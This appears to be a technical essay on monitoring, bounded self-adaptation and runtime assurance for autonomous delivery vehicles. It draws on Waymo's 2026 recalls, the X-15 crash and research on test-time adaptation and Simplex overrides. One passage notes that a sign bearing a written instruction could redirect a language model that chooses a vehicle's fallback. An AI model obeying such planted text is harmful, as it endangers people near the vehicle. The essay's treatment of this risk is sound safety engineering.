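With these numbers, 0.94% of alarms are real. If every alarm became a request for help, the assistants would receive about 12 requests a minute on an ordinary day, and they can answer five. Researchers often report results at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which would give this fleet about 360,000 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 with no drop in the detection rate.

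Acting only after three alarms in a row would still leave many false alarms, because they tend to occur in runs. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, and would occur about once in 139 days. But the checks are one second apart, and a low sun that triggers a false alarm now will probably still trigger one a second later. If a false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.8, which amounts to about 4,600 times a day. Even if every true alarm passed the same test, fewer than 1.5% of the remaining alarms would be real. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response by two seconds, during which a vehicle at full speed travels 20 m, the whole distance at which it can reliably detect a person.

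Adding a different kind of monitor helps more than repeating the first check. If a radar check had the same error rates as the camera check and its errors were independent, requiring both to raise an alarm would leave about 65 true alarms and 7 false ones a day. Real sensors are never fully independent, since conditions such as heavy rain can affect both, but the company has more reason to expect independent errors from a camera and a radar than from two consecutive camera frames.

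The system should also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Each vehicle would have about 36 false alarms a day. If it slowed to 5 m/s for 10 seconds after each, it would spend only six minutes of its 10-hour day in slow mode. It could request help only when an alarm lasts or another monitor confirms it. Grouping repeated alarms would further reduce the assistants' load. With the same 80% chance of repetition, the 7,200 false alarms form about 1,440 episodes, or 2.4 a minute, which five assistants could handle if the episodes were evenly spread.

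Many vehicles can raise alarms at once, because the same low sun or fog reaches them all. Abraham and colleagues discuss this problem for drones. They filter out brief fluctuations with a hysteresis band, in which the score must cross one threshold to start an alarm and a different one to end it. When several drones raise alarms at once and the operator can't handle them all, the system ranks them, and the lower-ranked drones make their own decisions as best they can until the operator is free. That may be acceptable for a drone searching a river, but a delivery vehicle near a crossing should stay slow or stop while it waits, because the alarm means its own decisions may be unreliable.

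### No detector works for every novelty

Better algorithms can reduce these errors but not remove them. A detector divides all possible inputs into those it accepts and those it flags. If a new condition produces only inputs that the detector accepts, the detector will miss it. Moving the boundary changes which conditions the detector misses, but it can only be sure of catching every condition if it flags every input.

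The overlap between familiar and changed conditions sets a limit on any detector:

d ≤ f + V

where V is the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. It is 0 if both conditions produce exactly the same mix of inputs and 1 if no input can come from both. If V is 0.3 and the company tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no algorithm can detect more than 30.1% of the changed inputs. Black ice can look almost exactly like wet asphalt to a camera, so V is close to 0 and more training won't help much. A road temperature sensor would, because it adds a measurement on which the two conditions differ.

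Even when conditions do differ, a system may be unable to learn a good detector. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that any learnable problem must meet, and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios. They use the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning, in which a problem is learnable if an algorithm given enough examples will, with high probability, come close to the best achievable result. They also note that some assumptions behind their theorems may not hold in practice.

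Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think existing theory is too pessimistic about methods that work reasonably well in practice. Broadly, a class of problems is uniformly learnable if one number of examples is enough for every problem in it, and non-uniformly learnable if the number can depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. But if the number depends on a change that nobody has foreseen, the delivery company can't know in advance whether it has collected enough examples.

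### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards the model's wrong predictions, not by whether it recognises unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs. They call the detection of wrong predictions out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, adopts the same standard, under which a good monitor accepts an input when the model's answer is right and rejects it otherwise. According to the study, even the training data usually contains images the model gets wrong.

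Detecting unfamiliar images is different from detecting a model's errors. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and gets 20 of the unfamiliar images and 20 of the 900 familiar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 100, including 80 that the model had classified correctly, and would miss half of the 40 errors. A bright pink van may be unfamiliar but still easy to recognize as a vehicle, while the model may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on a familiar street.

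The objection is a sound criticism of how researchers score monitors, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful. A vehicle can't check its outputs against the right answer while driving, and a monitor that predicts errors has to learn from past ones, so it may be unreliable when conditions change. Unfamiliar inputs also matter when the model happens to get them right. Hodge and colleagues note that a developer's safety claims apply only within the stated design domain, so outside it the vehicle is operating without evidence that it is safe, even if nothing goes wrong. They also define out-of-distribution detection broadly enough to include finding unsafe outputs, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

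Not all errors are dangerous. Mistaking a van for a lorry rarely matters, but placing a pedestrian 3 m too far away can. The delivery company should therefore count how many false alarms each monitor raises and how many errors it catches that would affect braking or steering. The company can use unfamiliarity as one of several signals.

### How well detection works outside benchmarks

Benchmark scores for out-of-distribution detection are a poor guide to performance on the road. In experiments on popular research datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good scores can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft that use cameras to land, also treats such detection as at best a rough proxy for the model's actual errors. Researchers can count the misses in a benchmark because they know which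 inputs are unfamiliar, but a fleet operator learns of a miss only if somebody notices its consequences. Much of the public evidence from real roads therefore comes from incidents.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is a well-documented example. Its cars had started carrying passengers on freeways the year before. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists one event on 11 April and five more on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided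 to recall the software of 3,871 vehicles.

The report says the cars could enter such zones at speed because they failed to recognise them, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first cause is a failure of detection, while the second is a failure to act properly on what the car has detected, which a better monitor alone wouldn't fix. In either case, the cars drove on when they should have fallen back to safer behaviour. Waymo's flood recall a month earlier more clearly involved a failure to act. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

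The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. An up-to-date list from the road authority is a better guide to planned closures than the camera. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

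The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

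California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". The department said cars had entered a construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then also suspended freeway driving in its other markets but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

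On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

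Waymo stated that no collisions or injuries resulted from the closed-lane events. That statement doesn't cover the recall over manual traffic control, and it is limited evidence even for the freeway cases. If the 11 autumn events had been independent, having no collisions would still be compatible with a risk as high as 24% per event (the upper 95% confidence limit). They were probably not independent, because the cars run similar software and several sometimes reached the same closure on the same day. In such cases, a fleet-wide monitor could warn the other cars away from that stretch of road after the first one enters a closed lane.

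None of these reports includes the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the incidents. They do show that Waymo three times returned its cars to freeways, or kept them there, after a correction that proved insufficient: its April changes, its June software and its 6 November update. Before the cars can return, California now requires evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off all freeways in the meantime.

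## Deciding how far the system may change itself

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond to it. The delivery company prepares the simplest responses, such as slowing down or parking, in advance. Other methods let a vehicle adjust numbers in its controller, retrain part of its perception model while driving, or work out a response to a scene nobody has described to it. A system with more freedom to modify itself can cope with more kinds of change, but engineers can prove less about what it will do.

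### Switching among prepared configurations

Much self-adaptive software follows a monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. A managing program collects measurements from the main system, determines whether something is wrong, selects a remedy and applies it. In a delivery vehicle, the program might find that mapped posts are coming into view late and switch to slow mode within a second. The loop handles only symptoms and remedies that the designers have listed, but this limit lets engineers test every configuration before release. Six configurations allow 30 switches from one to another, which is few enough to test as well.

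One symptom can have several causes. For example, either fog or a dirty lens can make the posts appear late. In *Who Is Responsible?*, Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues (2026) let designers list several remedies for a symptom, each with an estimated chance of success. Their loop also tracks which components depend on which, so when a camera and the image software that relies on it both fail, the loop repairs the camera first. In tests with three simulated faults at a time, unnecessary full restarts fell from 1.01 to 0.07 per run when the loop used this information along with the severity of each fault and the cost of each remedy.

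The same method showed no clear advantage on a standard benchmark, in which a simulated underwater robot searches for a pipeline and inspects it. The robot inspected an average of 62.69 m with this method and 62.70 m with a simpler, hand-written decision tree. Wiedholz and colleagues removed nine runs with unusually long searches from their own results, but took the figures for the other methods from an earlier publication. A simple list of responses may be enough when faults come one at a time.

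The loop can also relax a requirement temporarily. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) tested this on a similar simulated robot. If the robot loses sight of the pipeline, it normally has 5 seconds to find it again. The loop may extend this to up to 15 seconds in murky water, and if thrusters fail it may lower the required thrust from 100 newtons to as little as 50. Designers set both ends of each range. An optimisation program looks for the smallest relaxation that would let the robot meet the requirement, according to a model of its movement, and tightens the requirement again when conditions improve.

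Over 100 random scenarios, the robot inspected an average of 86.10 m of pipeline, compared with 49.63 m under an existing method with fixed responses. Its results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.68 m compared with 23.30 m. The optimisation added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle. That fits within the underwater robot's half-second cycle, but a delivery vehicle at full speed would travel 3.5 m in that time. Chu and Garlan note that their method is poorly suited to safety requirements that allow no compromise, such as avoiding collisions. The delivery company could therefore let a vehicle relax its delivery time requirement, but not its stopping distance requirement.

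### Adjusting a controller's settings

Adaptive control changes numbers inside a controller continuously, often many times a second. Suppose that a delivery vehicle's brakes weaken when wet. The software requests a deceleration r, the controller sends the command θr, and the vehicle actually decelerates at bθr. Here b is the effectiveness of the brakes, which is 1 when they are dry and 0.5 when they are wet. The controller doesn't know b, but it can measure the error e = bθr − r. Ten times a second, it updates its multiplier:

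θ_new = θ − g·e·r

The constant g sets how fast the system adapts. The correct multiplier is 1/b, and each update multiplies the error, which is the current multiplier's distance from 1/b, by 1 − g·b·r². With g = 0.1, wet brakes and a gentle stop at 2 m/s², this factor is 0.8, so the error shrinks by 20% with each update and by 89% in a second.

In an emergency stop at 5 m/s² with dry brakes, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 1 × 25, or −1.5. The error now changes sign and grows by half at every update, so a setting that worked well in every gentle stop makes the controller unstable. A vehicle that starts out braking 0.5 m/s² too hard will next brake 0.75 m/s² too gently, then 1.13 too hard, then 1.69 too gently.

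Engineers can prevent this by dividing the correction by 1 + r². With g = 0.5, the factor then lies between 0.5 and 1 for any braking request and any b up to 1, so the error always shrinks. This proof assumes that the brakes respond before the next update and that a stronger command always produces more deceleration. The second assumption fails on ice, where the road limits deceleration, an effect engineers call saturation. If the software requests 2 m/s² and the road allows only 1, θ rises by 0.2 at each update, from 1 to 3 in a second. If the wheels then reach dry asphalt, the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 2. The remedy is to stop adapting while the wheels are slipping and to cap θ.

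### The X-15 crash of November 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at high altitude, so no single controller setting suited the whole flight. The third of the three planes therefore carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). The controller raised its gain, which is how far it moved a surface for a given error, until the system began to oscillate slightly. It then tried to hold the gain near that point by keeping the oscillation small.

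The controller flew 65 times. It did not need accurate advance knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics, and it handled best during reentry, when conditions changed fastest. But electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could push the gain too low, and slack in the mechanical linkage could leave it too high during descent. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control had used up all their available movement.

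Major Michael Adams made his last flight in the plane on 15 November 1967. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing a minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet (27 km), and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions. Ground control acknowledged Adams's report of warning lights but kept telling him that the flight looked good.

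The plane slowly turned away from its direction of travel. Adams had switched the main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and the evidence suggests he later read it as if it were in its normal mode. He also took manual control of the small steering rockets, apparently forgetting to disengage the adaptive controller. The plane went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and close to five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014).

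Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01, and 29 seconds later the plane came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The plane started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

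Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations destroyed the plane and that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented them. They add that the electrical fault started the sequence, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. So the controller was one of several causes. Its weakness resembles the one in the example of brakes on ice. According to NASA, large commands in earlier incidents saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillations that the controller used to set its gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

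Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later designed a replacement controller that calculates how much of the error comes from saturated control surfaces and adapts only to the rest, which allows a proof of stability. In simulation, it recovered from a failure that a model of the original controller could not handle. Their claim that such a design would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe goes too far, because they represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and did not simulate a pilot misreading an instrument.

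NASA chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. An adaptive part changes a gain that multiplies the output of a conventional controller with fixed settings, as VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues describe in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*. It raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when it detects unwanted vibration. When the gain is 1, the rocket flies on the conventional controller alone, so the adaptive part has a well-understood state to return to. NASA (2015) reports that engineers tested the software in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) covers the software's route to the uncrewed Artemis I mission.

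### Learned adaptation in robots

A robot can learn how to adapt before it is put to use. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and three colleagues enabled a six-legged robot to walk again after damage. A simulation of the intact robot first produced about 13,000 different gaits, each with a predicted speed. The damaged robot tried the most promising gait, measured its real speed and revised its predictions for similar gaits. It stopped searching once no untried gait looked much better than the best it had found. It recovered from five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, in under two minutes each time. But this method only suits situations where failed attempts are safe, so a delivery vehicle can't use it to try out several ways of braking in traffic.

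*RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, by Ashish Kumar and colleagues in 2021, describes a method that avoids these trials. In simulation, one neural network learned to walk while receiving eight numbers that summarised conditions such as friction and load. A second network learned to estimate those numbers from the last half-second of movement. On the real four-legged robot, the second network updated its estimate ten times a second, while the weights of both networks stayed fixed. The robot could carry 12 kg, about its own weight. It succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. However, the method gives no guarantee about conditions that the simulation left out.

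In 2022, Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues combined learning with adaptive control in *Neural-Fly enables rapid learning for agile flight in strong winds*. A network trained on 12 minutes of flight data learned a set of force patterns that occur across different winds. In flight, the drone adjusts only how much of each pattern to add, using the same kind of update law as the brake example. It flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 m/s, about twice the strongest wind in its training data. The team also proved that the tracking error shrinks to within a bound, which is larger if the learned patterns fit the real forces poorly or if the wind changes quickly.

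More recent work gives the network a longer memory. *LocoFormer*, by Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal in 2025, trained one network on a huge variety of randomly generated simulated robots. The network then controlled real legged and wheeled robots it had never encountered, and coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases, it used what happened in early falls to move better in later attempts. This method handles a much wider range of changes than the eight numbers used in 2021. Its adaptation is also harder to bound, because no small set of settings represents what the network has learned about its current body.

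### Updating a perception model on live data

A camera model can also adjust itself to new conditions such as fog. Nobody labels the images during a delivery, so the update needs a goal that it can compute without the right answers. A common choice is to make the model more certain by reducing the entropy of its output:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to class i. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. After each batch of images, the software changes a weight w by

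w_new = w − η ∂H/∂w

where η is the step size. Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced this approach in *Tent* in 2021. They changed only the numbers that scale and shift signals between layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights, and reduced errors on artificially corrupted images. The method presumes that the model is mostly right to begin with, so that greater certainty usually means greater accuracy.

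An update that lowers the average entropy (uncertainty) of a model's predictions can do harm. Suppose a model gives each image a score z, positive for "empty road" and negative for "pedestrian", and the probability of an empty road is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In a batch of ten images, nine show empty road and score 1, and one shows a pedestrian and scores −0.5. The update can change one number, which is added to every score. With a step size of 1, three updates on this batch raise every score by 0.54. The average entropy falls from 0.59 to 0.49, an improvement by the update's measure, but the pedestrian's score rises to 0.04, so the model now labels the pedestrian as empty road.

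If this continues, the model can collapse onto one answer for every image, which gives it an entropy close to zero. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found that such methods can fail when batches are very small, mix several conditions or contain mostly one class. A delivery vehicle on a long, quiet street would produce such batches. In *RDumb* (2023), Ori Press and colleagues tested methods over long periods, and all but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the best existing methods.

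No general proof exists that an update without labels will help. The company could test each updated model on 1,000 stored, labelled images and reject it if accuracy fell. This would catch a collapse, but the stored images were taken under the old conditions, so a good score would not show that the model had adapted to the new ones.

### Extending the system's model beyond its design domain

A system can also revise its estimate of what is likely to happen next, instead of changing its perception. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SAVE, developed at the University of York. In the paper's example, a crewless ship classifies its surroundings by the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high for each) and by whether the shortest time to a collision is short or long. This gives 18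 possible situations (3 × 3 × 2). Test data provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other, or to a failure.

The ship updates these probabilities as it sails. A program called a model checker then calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations. If that chance exceeds a set limit, the software finds the most dangerous situation, plans to stop the ship if it occurs, and repeats the calculation. It can do this for up to four situations.

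In 20 simulated variants with random disturbances, a fixed controller broke at least one limit every time, while SAVE stayed within all the limits in 14. But the limits were extremely lax, allowing a chance of just under 95% of a near-collision within 50 situations, and just under 99% of having too little time to react. If the risk is the same in each situation, 95% over 50 situations is about 5.8% in each. The experiment shows that the calculation can run and change the ship's behaviour, but not that the ship is safe.

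The guarantee also depends on the model's assumption that stopping is safe. Once the software blocks a situation, the model treats a ship that has entered it as staying there and never reaching a failure. But a stopped ship can still be hit, just as a stopped car can still block an ambulance. The method also adjusts probabilities only for situations that its attributes can describe, so it cannot represent something like the children's reflective tape.

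Even the probabilities can be hard to update. Suppose tests recorded one failure in 1,000 junction crossings, but then conditions change and two of the next ten crossings fail. Pooling all the data gives a failure rate of 0.3%, which hides the change. Using only the new data gives 20%, but with so few crossings the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. A cautious system would act on the upper figure until it had more data.

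### Letting a language model choose a response

A language or vision-language model can use general knowledge that the designers never put into an autonomous vehicle. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Amine Elhafsi and colleagues considered scenes such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A car's detector may correctly find the lights, yet the car should not obey them. Given a description of the scene, a language model can recognise why it is odd.

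The main practical problem is time, because a delivery vehicle at full speed can't safely wait even two seconds for an answer. Rohan Sinha and colleagues proposed a solution in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). A fast check compares the scene with familiar ones. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model chooses among prepared fallbacks while the controller follows a path that keeps all of them possible. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), Milan Ganai and colleagues did more of the work in advance. Their system consults the models during normal operation, so it already has possible fallbacks when an alarm comes.

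Engineers can prove that the fallbacks stay within reach, provided that the answer arrives within the assumed time and the model of the vehicle's motion is accurate, but they can't prove that the language model will choose the right one. The language model might correctly identify the tape as part of a children's game, then wrongly conclude that the vehicle can drive on while a child is still holding one end. Someone could also hold up a sign with a written instruction, which the language model might follow. The company should therefore let it choose only between actions that are acceptable even if it chooses badly, such as slowing down, parking or requesting help.

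### Whether to freeze a system after approval

The strongest reason to freeze a system is that test results apply only to the version engineers tested. If a fleet drives N hours without a given kind of failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N per hour. Engineers could show that the delivery fleet's rate is below one in 10,000 hours after it drove 30,000 hours without such a failure, which would take 15 days. If the software changed significantly every week, each version would accumulate only 14,000 hours, enough to show a rate below about one in 4,700 hours. If each vehicle learned separately, there would be 200 versions, each driving only 70 hours a week.

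Adaptation can also conceal faults. According to NASA, X-15 pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the adaptive controller compensated for the failures. This is an advantage until the controller can no longer compensate. The controller also removed familiar cues, such as the nose dropping as the plane loses speed, which made pilots somewhat uncomfortable.

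But a frozen system can still become unsafe. On the worst road that the company's grip limit allows, a delivery vehicle at full speed can only just stop within the 20 m at which it detects a person. If wet brakes halve its deceleration and its controller doesn't compensate, it needs 35 m to stop. In a review of launch vehicle data from 1990 to 2002, NASA found that better guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that resulted from other malfunctions. That figure is tentative and covers much more than adaptive control, but it suggests that some vehicles lost under fixed controllers could have been saved.

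Supporters of freezing can reasonably reply that the vehicle should slow down when its brakes weaken, and that engineers can improve the software between releases. But slowing down requires a monitor that detects the weak brakes, and reviewed updates can fail too, as Waymo's repeated corrections for closed freeway lanes showed. Designing for the worst case can also leave a vehicle stuck. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever pedestrians come too close, and so would never get moving again in a crowd. Fraunhofer's solution is a second set of safety rules for starting from a standstill, under which the vehicle creeps into gaps while checking that people are making way.

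How far a system should be allowed to change itself depends on which part is changing. A brake multiplier has a known range, engineers can test both ends of it, and its effect can be measured within a second, but none of this is true of a perception model. It makes sense for the delivery company to freeze its perception model between approved updates and let the brake multiplier change on the road. The multiplier's update law and limits should stay frozen too, so that an assessor can examine every value the multiplier may reach.

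### Rules for bounding adaptation

The company could apply the following limits.

| What may change | By how much | How fast | When to stop adapting | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0 to 10 m/s | Down at once; up only under the rules for recovery | When the speed sensors disagree | Restore the limit after a check |
| Brake multiplier θ | 1 to 2 | At most 0.5 per second | When wheels slip or the brakes reach their limit | Slow to 5 m/s, then return to 1 |
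| Perception model | No change on the road | Only in approved updates | Not applicable | Reinstall the previous version |
| Response to a strange scene | Slow down, park or request help | One choice per alarm | When no answer arrives within 1 s | Park, unless an assistant advises otherwise |

A vehicle should never be able to change the limits themselves, the monitors that enforce them or the fallback it uses when they fail. Similarly, Fraunhofer says a system may select rules to suit its situation, but engineers should decide what level of risk is acceptable. An outside override can add protection by keeping the vehicle's behaviour within a safe region, whatever its settings.

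The range for each setting should be no wider than the company can test, including in combination with the other settings. Three settings with two extremes each have eight combinations of extremes, while ten settings have 1,024. The company should also test what happens when a setting is wrong for the conditions. With θ capped at 2, a vehicle that moves from ice to dry asphalt brakes at most twice as hard as the software requested. Without the cap, it would brake three times as hard after only a second on the ice.

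The speed of adaptation should depend on how quickly a monitor can detect a mistake. If a monitor needs 0.5 seconds to detect that the vehicle is braking wrongly, and an error of 0.25 in θ is tolerable, θ should change by no more than 0.25/0.5, or 0.5 per second. At that rate, adapting fully to wet brakes takes two seconds, which is too slow for an emergency. The vehicle should therefore test its brakes gently at the start of each trip and after driving through deep water.

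Adaptation should stop whenever the measurements it relies on lose their meaning, as they do during saturation. It should also stop at the end of its range, and the vehicle should report this as a fault. A multiplier that reaches 2 may mean that the brakes are failing and that the controller has been masking the failure. Vehicles should record smaller changes too, so that the company notices if θ rises slowly over several weeks. They should not copy each other's settings automatically, because one bad value could then reach all 200 vehicles.

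Undoing a change can be dangerous. If the brakes are wet and θ is 2, an immediate return to 1 halves the vehicle's braking. The vehicle would then need 35 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 10 m from 5 m/s, so it should slow down before it resets θ. The reset should also happen automatically when a person takes over. Adams had to remember to disengage the X-15's controller separately, while malfunction lights were on and the plane was already hard to control.

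## Keeping an adapting system inside a checked safe region

The limits on adaptation keep each setting on a delivery vehicle within its tested range, but they don't make every action safe. A vehicle whose settings are all in range can still drive at full speed towards a parked van that its perception model has missed. Runtime assurance adds a check on what the vehicle is about to do, and a simple controller that takes over if the planned action fails the check.

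### How the Simplex architecture works

The standard form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that engineers can't verify, such as a neural network, with a simple one that they can, such as a program that only brakes in a straight line. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

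1. The capable controller proposes an action, such as continuing at 10 m/s.
2. A monitor predicts where the vehicle would be after that action, and how fast it would be moving.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still prevent harm from there.
4. If it could, the vehicle carries out the proposal. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system back to safety without causing harm on the way. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A vehicle driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 5 m away hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The system therefore has to switch to the simple controller at the edge of the recoverable region, while it still appears to be operating normally.

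This arrangement suits a system that adapts, because the capable controller can change without invalidating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* under three main conditions. The check must permit only safe actions, the simple controller must work when it takes over, and the capable controller must be unable to bypass the check. If each condition holds with a known probability, the chance of a violation has an upper limit that is the same for every capable controller, even one installed halfway through a trip.

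If the delivery company installed new driving software, it would have to restart the software's count of failure-free hours, but the evidence for the override would hold. The company would still have to test the new software, because software that drives badly would keep triggering the override. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language or vision-language models, whose behaviour engineers can't fully specify.

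### When the override has to act

Suppose the delivery vehicle's simple controller takes 0.5 s to start braking and then slows the vehicle at 4 m/s². From a speed of v, it needs a distance of

s = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 4)

At 10 m/s this is 5 + 12.5, or 17.5 m. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the vehicle moves 1 m between checks, so the monitor should reject any proposal that would leave less than 17.5 m at the next check. The vehicle reliably detects a person 20 m ahead, so it has only 2.5 m, or a quarter of a second, to spare.

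Now suppose the road is unexpectedly slippery and braking falls by half, to 2 m/s². The same stop takes 5 + 25, or 30 m. An override that still acts at 17.5 m would let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 7.1 m/s (25 km/h), even though every part had worked as designed. Acting earlier is not enough, because the vehicle may not detect a person until 20 m. It has to be driving more slowly already. With only 17.5 m clear, its speed must satisfy

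0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 17.5

which gives a limit of about 7.4 m/s. With the full 20 m clear, the limit is 8 m/s.

The fallback therefore has its own assumptions, which an unforeseen change can break. Some of them may be wrong even in ordinary conditions. Braking at 4 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.41, but the company's register permits full speed on any road with at least 0.34. On a road that only just meets that limit, the vehicle needs the whole 20 m to stop, so an override set for 17.5 m would act too late even within the operational design domain. The company should check the simple controller against the register as carefully as it checks the rest of the vehicle.

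### Making smaller corrections

A Simplex override does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. A safety filter instead adjusts the capable controller's commands by as little as possible. Engineers first define a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a vehicle approaching a parked van, h can be the spare stopping distance:

h = d − v²/8

Here d is the distance that will remain when the brakes respond, half a second from now. The filter then finds the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition:

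dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. With α = 1 per second, a 5 m margin may shrink at no more than 5 m/s and a 1 m margin at no more than 1 m/s. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts inside the safe region stays there.

If b is the braking, then dh/dt = −v + vb/4. At 10 m/s, the condition becomes b ≥ 4 − 0.4αh. With α = 1, the filter would require the following braking from a vehicle still travelling at 10 m/s:

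| Distance to the van now | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 m | 10 m | None |
| 22.5 m | 5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.5 m | 3 m/s² |
| 17.5 m | 0 m | 4 m/s² |

If the driving software commands 1 m/s² of braking at 22.5 m, the filter raises it to 2 m/s², but it would leave a command of 3 m/s² unchanged. A larger α makes the braking later and sharper. With α = 2, the filter would require no braking at 22.5 m.

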